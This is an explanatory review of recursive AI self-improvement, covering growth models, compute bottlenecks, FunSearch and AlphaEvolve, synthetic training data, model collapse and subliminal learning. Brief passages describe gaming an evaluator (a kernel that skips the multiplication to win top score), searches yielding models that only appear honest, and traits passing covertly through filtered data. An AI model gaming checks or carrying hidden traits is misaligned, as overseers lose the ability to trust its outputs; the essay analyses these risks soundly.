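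In August 2026 Ord showed that generation time determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve passes every finite level. If each round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite. An asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

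Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they never produce an asymptote. The gains can be surprisingly modest and may even shrink from round to round, as long as their sum would eventually exceed any fixed amount.

Ord's example of a loop that qualifies comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In theory, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

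The eight-month asymptote in Eth and Davidson's example depends on doublings that take days, then seconds, then millionths of a second. They do consider the time needed to train new systems. They calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would fit into eight months. If each run takes nine tenths as long, the series would fit into twenty months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can keep falling like this. If generation times reach a minimum while each round still improves the software by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential and very fast, then levels off as it nears some other limit.

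Few people in the field, if any, expect AI capability to become literally infinite, but Ord's result is useful for deciding what to monitor. A company whose models improve by a larger percentage every month is not necessarily heading for an asymptote, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord's result also has a consequence for tool AI, though he does not draw it himself. If a person must review every round of improvement, no round can be shorter than the human decisions in it, as with Drexler's rounds. Generation time therefore has a minimum, and a loop made only of tools cannot have a vertical asymptote.

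Such a loop could still be very fast. With one review a day, software would become about 38 times as efficient in a year if each round gained 1%, and almost 1,400 times as efficient if each round gained 2%. The floor also disappears once the reviewer starts approving a hundred rounds at a time, or lets a program approve them, which would be tempting for a company with competitors. A loop without people would probably have a much lower floor, set by training and testing.

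### Would AI researchers run out of computers?

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for running themselves. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million new researchers may find themselves waiting for the same machines. A common way to describe research that needs both labour and experiments is a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^a E^(1−a)

R is total research effort, E is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of labour. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles R. If a is one third, multiplying labour alone by 1,000 multiplies R by only 10.

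Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how to infer these weights from spending. A company that minimizes its costs will divide its research budget between the inputs in proportion to their exponents. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, so a third is a reasonable value to try for a. If R replaces L in the research equation and E stays fixed, the condition for runaway growth changes from λ > β to aλ > β. With a at one third, r would have to be above 3 instead of above 1. Most of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, from before they allowed for fixed hardware, would then be too low.

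Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also lets experiments run on less computing power. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. E then grows in step with A, and the condition goes back to λ > β. This reply is weaker if experiments on small models become less informative as the largest models grow, which Eth and Davidson accept may happen. They hope researchers could still learn a lot from small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also save computing power by finding bugs before a test and stopping hopeless tests early.

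The Cobb-Douglas form is fairly favourable to an explosion, because it implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, progress will stall at a level set by the available computing power, no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power and vice versa, and their baseline estimate favoured an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe those findings as inconclusive.

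They also cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is true of good algorithms in general, many new ones would be useless without more chips. Alternatively, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because they knew larger machines were coming. They might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing, but nobody has tested this.

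### Training time and the supply of ideas

Long training runs are another obstacle. Eth and Davidson think these runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, and cite an estimate that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long. Developers could shorten each run, or rely on scaffolds and light retraining, which take much less time. Ord is sceptical of that last option because he expects that an AI repeatedly rewriting the software around a fixed model would find some improvements and then run out.

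The research equation allows for ideas getting harder to find, through β, but it assumes that the difficulty rises smoothly and never stops progress altogether. Some kinds of improvement have a low limit. As Cunningham and colleagues note, if a piece of code uses half of a chip's capacity, programmers can at most double its efficiency. They also show how AI could speed up progress temporarily. Suppose that training involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one free would halve the total cost, but further progress would depend on the other process.

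Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, while developers used close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models of early 2025. If a brain can learn so much with so little computation, AI training should have considerable room to improve. The comparison depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computation, and it doesn't show how hard those improvements would be to achieve.

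### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues investigated whether AI has already passed the threshold. Since people still do much of the research, they could not assume L = CA. They replaced it with two quantities: how much AI capability rises as software improves, and how much research effort rises as capability increases. In their model, an explosion requires the product of these two quantities and r to exceed 1.

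They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On these figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. The index had risen 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, and the company's staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which comes to 9% a point. The true figure is probably lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high.

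In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the gap is much wider, with the loop five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself. Estimates of the gap may depend heavily on how far to trust what staff say about their own productivity. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, the lowest figure in a survey by the evaluation group METR, the gain would be about 2% per point and the loop would be about seven times too weak.

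Naam also argues that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep progressing at the same pace, and that impressive test results translate into much smaller gains in real research. He still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

The best reply to Naam is that an average over the past can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows much heavier use, but not how much faster research became. Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because its course depends on returns at levels nobody has reached.

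All of these productivity figures come from a period when researchers were using coding agents, so we cannot infer from them how strong the loop would be if the same researchers had only models that answer questions.

### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a world limited to AI tools with a world of autonomous agents. It models the whole economy rather than AI research alone, so A now stands for technology in general. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of physical capital and labour, with a weight of 0.35 on capital.

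In "Tool World", AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive but cannot work alone. In "Agent World", AI can replace people completely. Each agent does the work of one to ten ordinary workers or one to twenty researchers, and the number of agents grows with spending on computers. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, their number can also grow faster as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

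| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, the simulated economy with agents was on average 3.55 times as large as the one with tools. The economy with tools did better in about 2% of the simulations, mostly where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

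When agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they made up more than 90%, it was far faster by 2045, though the report gives the difference as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year in different places. The remaining people did not hold the agents back, because the model adds human and AI research together. Sytsma's explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so growth rose sharply only once there were enough agents to outweigh that difficulty.

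Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap between the two worlds follows directly from his assumptions, since only Tool World depends on the number of human researchers. The simulation results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. There is no direct evidence for this number, and Sytsma varied it by a factor of 1,000. He also assumed that agents would be safe and could substitute perfectly for people, and that the economy would adjust without disruption.

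The comparison is also a poor test of what agency contributes. Tool World contains only narrow AI, and its tools give researchers the same percentage boost for twenty years. Because the tools never get better at helping to build their successors, Tool World leaves out the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson study. Neither world includes a highly capable model that answers any research question and improves every year.

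Sytsma calculated that Tool World's safety and other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the growth lost by 2045. He considers that a fairly low bar if agents carry a real risk of human extinction. The loss would be larger over a longer period, because the gap between the two economies would probably keep widening.

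## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: models that propose, programs that select

In Drexler's imagined round of improvement, one service proposes network designs and another tests them. Google DeepMind has built two systems that work similarly. FunSearch (2023) used a language model to find new results in mathematics, and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), found ways to train Google's language models faster. In both systems, the model writes a piece of code and stops, and ordinary software determines what happens to it.

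### One turn of the loop

The user starts by writing two programs. One is an evaluator, which runs a candidate solution and gives it a score. The other is a first attempt at a solution, which can be very crude. A scaffold then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a few programs from a database of earlier attempts, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks the language model for a better version.
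3. It sends the new program to the evaluator, which runs and scores it.
4. It discards the program if it crashed or gave an invalid answer, and otherwise adds it to the database for use in later prompts.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and tried it on bin packing. The task is to fit items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible, choosing a box for each item as it arrives. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest box that still has room for it.

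Suppose each box holds 150 units and items range in size from 20 to 100. An item of size 60 arrives, and two open boxes have 75 and 135 units free. Best fit chooses the box with 75 and leaves a gap of 15, too small for any item. FunSearch started from best fit and found a rule that uses the fullest box only if the item would fill it almost completely. Here it would choose the other box, leaving 75 units in each. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more boxes than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule for that test used only 0.03% more.

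A typical FunSearch prompt contained two earlier versions of a function, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, followed by the header of a v2. The model only had to continue the text. Nobody trained it on the problem, and it stayed the same throughout the search, so all the progress accumulated in the database of programs.

Such a search can get stuck if every program in the database resembles one early success. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, or "islands". From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the remaining islands.

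### The cap set result

FunSearch's best-known discovery is a large cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸, or 6,561, points. The largest cap set mathematicians had found there had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

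The researchers supplied a simple program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The search started from a version that gave every point the same priority, and the experiments used about a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They also found that the results did not depend much on which model they used, which suggests that a large share of the improvement came from selection.

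People also did some of the work. In a related problem, about how quickly cap sets grow as dimensions are added, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This helped raise the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

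FunSearch could change one short function in a single programming language, and each test had to finish within about 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any language, and its tests can run for hours on many machines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It also uses stronger models and more informative prompts, so it needs thousands of proposals instead of millions.

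One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) when Google trains its Gemini models. It cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix and the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that engineering time fell from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the reduction as weeks to days.

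Another task, assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, resembled bin packing. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if its processor is half idle. AlphaEvolve found a scoring rule, a few lines long, that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. A simulator scored the candidate rules, and measurements after Google adopted this one confirmed the gain.

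In a third result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design tools independently found them later in the process.

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. The saving grows with matrix size, because a program can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks and apply the method again to multiply the blocks. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the number of multiplications for N × N matrices then grows roughly as N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. At N = 4,096, this means about 12% fewer multiplications, though running time also depends on additions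 and on moving data.

### What a 1% gain is worth

If training takes 1% less time, the same chips can do 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as much training in a given period. Google could use this to train its next model with 1% more computation, which users would be unlikely to notice. If further gains of the same size multiply together, the number n needed to double efficiency is:

(1/0.99)ⁿ = 2, so n = ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 69

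At one gain every three months, a doubling would take about 17 years. At one a week, it would take 16 months.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has risen about threefold a year, which is equivalent to 109 gains of 1% each year, or about one every three days. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain for Gemini was therefore worth about three days of normal progress. But Genewein and colleagues also attribute most of that progress to many small changes that add up, so a machine that could reliably produce small changes would be useful.

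AlphaEvolve could not keep finding similar savings in training time by improving the same kernel. If making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken about 5% of that time to begin with, so even eliminating its running time would save only about 5%. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the training process, many of which would need their own evaluators.

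Runaway growth requires gains that speed up later gains, and a 1% saving in computation does almost nothing to speed them up. The saving in engineers' time matters more, because engineers who can tune a kernel in days instead of months can tune many more kernels. Even so, Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and estimate that each round of improving AlphaEvolve takes months.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, uses the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and applies changes. It counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the improver gets better as well. During a search, AlphaEvolve can revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, but its language models stay fixed. It can become much better only after Google's staff train a better Gemini, which takes a full training run, and connect it. A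 better model should help, since AlphaEvolve did worse in an experiment that gave it only a small one.

### Results in 2026

By May 2026, Google's chip designers were using AlphaEvolve as a regular tool, according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That equals 69 successive gains of 1%, although Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Google DeepMind selected these successes, so they don't show how often the method fails.

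AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026, according to an update to the original announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The method can also be used without Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*, reports that MaxKernel, one of Google's newer systems for this kind of work, made eight kernels in commercial use an average of 2.32 times as fast as the human-written versions. This is a much larger gain than 23%, but the same speedup to a kernel that takes up 5% of a training run's time would still shorten the run by less than 3%.

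MaxKernel, which can run with or without a person in the loop, uses several agents. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, also used teams of agents, along with software that checks the results mathematically. The Japanese news site らぼまる, in *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), quotes their finding that the teams cut the computing resources needed for one fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8. It is hard to tell how much of this success came from using agents, because they ran on Gemini 4, a far stronger model than the Gemini 2.0 that powered the original AlphaEvolve.

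### Is the loop an agent?

Each time FunSearch calls its language model, the model writes one function. People wrote the code that scores these functions, and the scaffold, not the model, runs the search for higher scores from one attempt to the next.

Many researchers would call the whole loop an agent. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) calls it an "agentic framework". AlphaEvolve receives test results, selects which programs to develop and generates new ones, so it seems to fit the usual definition of an agent. It also behaves as if it prefers high scores to low ones, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness.

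*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as mimicking natural selection, a comparison that supports the case against calling it an agent. Natural selection produced wings without planning, and the scaffold similarly samples programs by a fixed rule, with no strategy for its next ten attempts. It can't ask for more computers or decide that a different problem would be more useful. In this respect it resembles Foster's example of software that runs a cluster of computers all day by a rule a developer chose.

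Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them doesn't affect how fast research goes, though it matters somewhat more for safety. A search that can only edit a rule for choosing tile sizes has almost no way to escape human control, whatever it is called. But a search can still produce something its users did not want. If an evaluator timed a kernel without checking the answers, a kernel that returned immediately without multiplying anything would get the top score. Google's engineers avoided this by letting AlphaEvolve change only the tile sizes, which cannot affect the answer.

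Writing a good scoring function can take more work than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Much of the system's apparent pursuit of a goal comes from that work.

However, the model's share of the work has grown. FunSearch relied on selecting from a huge number of mediocre guesses, while AlphaEvolve needed far fewer. AlphaEvolve still did worse when researchers turned off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. With a good enough model, a person may only need to make a single request.

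### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

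For many of these results, the evaluator was Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that Lean could check. A mathematician reading such a paper still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but does not have to trust the model's reasoning. Without Lean code, somebody has to read the proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches.

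In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch. Their method needs a score that rises gradually, so that the search can build on partial success, whereas a proof either passes or fails. A strong model makes this less of a problem. A pass-or-fail check is of little use if the model proves a theorem once in a million attempts, but if it succeeds once in ten, it needs only ten attempts on average, and the checker just has to pick out the proof that works.

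Lean can also verify results that an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's cannot score, and matrix multiplication provides an example. Mathematicians have had methods with an exponent below 2.38 since 1990, though these save work only on impractically large matrices. In October 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained an OpenAI method that lowers the exponent to 2.25. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces this proof to the same collection of machine-generated mathematics as the October results. An evaluator can score a multiplication method by counting its steps, but it cannot test every possible method to show that none is faster. Showing that requires a proof, and a computer has checked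 part of OpenAI's.

It is unclear how agentic the model was. It worked from a single prompt, so we know that people mostly did not guide the work as it went along, but not how many steps the model took. It might have reasoned at length and then written out a proof, as a very capable non-agentic model would. Or it might have run calculations, submitted drafts to Lean, read the error messages and made repairs, which would make it an agent in the ordinary sense. The number of manuscripts and the share with Lean code are consistent with either account, so the October release is good evidence that AI can do research with little human help, but weak evidence that it can do so without agency.

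### Research without a cheap test

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. This requirement rules out most work that depends on manual experiments, which includes much of biology and chemistry.

Computer science has fewer such obstacles, but tests can still require too much computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each proposal. A search with 2,000 proposals would then take 200,000 hours, which is within a large company's means. But if the only reliable test of a new training method is to train a leading model with it, nobody has enough computing for 2,000 tests. AlphaEvolve can try ideas on a small scale first and drop the poor ones, but this works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson accept that small experiments may become less reliable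 predictors.

Other research questions, such as which problem to work on next or why a model behaved strangely, have no obvious score. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as the simplicity of a program. The search will then favour programs that the model grades highly, including those it grades highly by mistake.

The method is therefore likely to speed up AI research unevenly. Engineers can time a kernel in seconds, but they have no equally reliable test of whether a powerful model is honest. A search for high scores on a poor test could produce a model that only appears honest. Some safety work has usable scores, and Google DeepMind lists safety measures for leading models among AlphaEvolve's applications. But efficiency is much easier to measure than safety, so a company that relies on such searches may find it easier to make its models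 more powerful than to make them safer.

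## Models that produce the training data of their successors

AlphaEvolve improved programs while the language model inside it stayed the same. A model can also improve its successor more directly by writing or grading the successor's training material, which engineers call synthetic data. The model still only generates text, while people and ordinary software choose the questions, check the output and run the training.

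### Learning from correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (*STaR*, 2022) wanted to train a model to reason in steps, but paying people to write worked solutions was expensive. They had thousands of problems with known answers, so they used the model to write solutions and kept the ones that ended in the right answer.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 word problems with an answer key. A language model writes a solution to each, and a script keeps the 3,000 that reach the correct answer. For the other 7,000 problems, the script gives the model the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, which yields another 1,000 usable solutions. The script deletes the hints so that these solutions look like unaided work. The developer trains a fresh copy of the original model on all 4,000 solutions, and the new model solves 4,500 of the problems, up from 3,000. It then writes the training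 set for the next round, which will include solutions to some harder problems. Later rounds might reach 5,200 and 5,500 before the model stops solving new problems.

The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). Its score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, almost matching a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and had trained on the answers alone. On school mathematics problems, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%. The older GPT-2 could not start the process even on simple addition, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

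The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. With five options per question, a guess is right a fifth of the time. If a model properly works out 2,500 of 10,000 questions and guesses the rest, 1,500 guesses will pass, and 37.5% of the new training set will contain worthless reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw such cases and left filtering them out as an open problem.

### Graders and teachers

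Many tasks have no answer key. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a short list of written principles. The model first criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles, and engineers train it on the rewrites. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits better. Engineers use those choices to train a scoring program, which supplies the reward in later training. People write the principles but no longer have to judge each answer for harmfulness.

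Researchers have since used models to grade office work. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a model being trained produces documents, slides and spreadsheets, and a judge model scores them against a list of criteria and reference files. The researchers also synthesized the criteria and reference files, so training rewards the model for following any mistakes in them.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another, usually larger model (the teacher). The simplest way is to train the student on text the teacher generated. The student can learn more from each token if it also trains on the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "Monday" a probability of 0.8 and "Tuesday" 0.2, its text will usually contain just "Monday", but the probabilities also show that "Tuesday" was a reasonable choice.

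Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)], over all tokens v

Here p_S is the student's probability for a token and p_T is the teacher's. If the student gives "Monday" and "Tuesday" 0.5 each, D is 0.22. D falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

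DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses distillation to combine models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate expert models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, but it can still speed up research, because replacing a large model with an equally good small one is a gain in software efficiency.

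### Synthetic data in recent models

Developers now use synthetic data at every stage of training. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training Arcee's model Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web pages. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

Rephrasing a text adds few facts, but it helps a model learn more from the facts already in it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested this on models of up to 2 billion parameters, using a deliberately limited amount of human text. Synthetic text based on the human documents provided up to 5.2 times as many effective training tokens as repeating the documents.

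A small model can be trained entirely on text that other models wrote. *It's All Training* (2026) turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. It trained a 600-million-parameter model on this synthetic text and, using the same amount of computing, two others on ordinary web documents and Wikipedia text. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. It did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which a limited set of articles cannot supply. A leading model wrote the examples used to train the models that generated the synthetic text, so part of the gain probably came from that model's abilities.

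Models also increasingly supply the tasks used in post-training. A training task for an agent needs instructions, files and a test of success. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared several ways of having a model write such tasks, and each took 194 to 210 attempts to produce 100 tasks that passed verification. Each accepted task took only about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that all the substantive changes in its model's post-training were in the data, not the algorithm. The data came from automated systems that produce tasks and the environments to practise them in.

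Within two months, that model was producing training data for another. *OriGent* (2026), which describes a system for hardware engineering, gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 8,861 tasks. The model produced 8,607 passing attempts, and *OriGent* kept 8,447 tasks after a further quality check. Over 95% of the tasks were kept, compared with 30% of solutions in the invented example above, because the model was a strong teacher working on tasks it could already handle.

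These attempts were records of an agent working, with a median length of 50 turns, so they are evidence about agents as much as about text generators. Rephrasing, grading and distillation are clearer evidence of what non-agentic models contribute, since a model can do all three by taking an input and returning an output.

### Model collapse

The main objection to this is that errors may build up as models learn from one another. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text, then had it read the collection in blocks of 64 tokens and predict the 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next generation on it, used that model to produce another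 collection, and so on.

They measured the damage by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original text, they reported a loss of "some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The writing also got worse, and the ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

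When models train on text written by earlier models, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a particular subject, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new passages. The chance that none of them mentions the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those passages can't learn about the subject, and neither can its successors. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple statistical model with a fixed sample size, the variety in the data eventually shrinks to zero.

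When they kept a random 10% of the real text in each generation, however, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models that train on synthetic data alone, and warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. But the experiment with OPT-125m used everything the model wrote without checking any of it, which is not how developers now work.

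### What checking can and cannot do

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, repeated the cycle with a second program as a checker. They first trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each round, the generator drew new digits, the checker kept the 10% that looked most real, and the generator trained on those. The images degenerated without the checker, but with it, the generator's error on a standard measure after 40 rounds was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures.

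The checker in the best runs had itself trained on the 60,000 real pictures. The generator never saw those pictures, but it received information about them through the checker's choices. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse. In a second experiment, a small language model learned to summarise news articles from its own best summaries, which the researchers chose by comparing them with human-written ones. The scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off.

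Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated rounds draw the learner towards whatever the checker believes. Leaving out random noise, the distance to the checker's belief shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ in each round:

distance after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × starting distance

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker's estimate is 9, and ρ is 0.8. A model that starts at 6 moves to 6.6, then to 7.1, and eventually to 9. It improves a great deal but never gets closer to the truth than the checker. A model that starts at 12 is almost exactly right after five rounds, at 9.98, but further training makes it worse until it also reaches 9.

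A good checker can still make synthetic data much more useful for training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection of synthetic data worked better than training on the full set of human-written data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking also relies on faults in the teacher showing up in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that challenges this assumption, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it often named the owl as its favourite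 animal.

The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but appeared for only four animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it for more animals but thought it fragile, because it usually disappeared if the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained with, and in 13% with no system prompt.

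Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained the whole network, and they concluded that adapters were responsible for the transfer. An adapter is a small add-on that developers often train to save computing power, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They noticed that the earlier comparison had used the same size of training step for every adapter, though small adapters need larger steps. After correcting this, they trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Training the whole network gave only 3%, but it too produced strong transfer with 500,000 sequences. The effect therefore does not depend on adapters,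 and a large data set can produce it when a small one does not.

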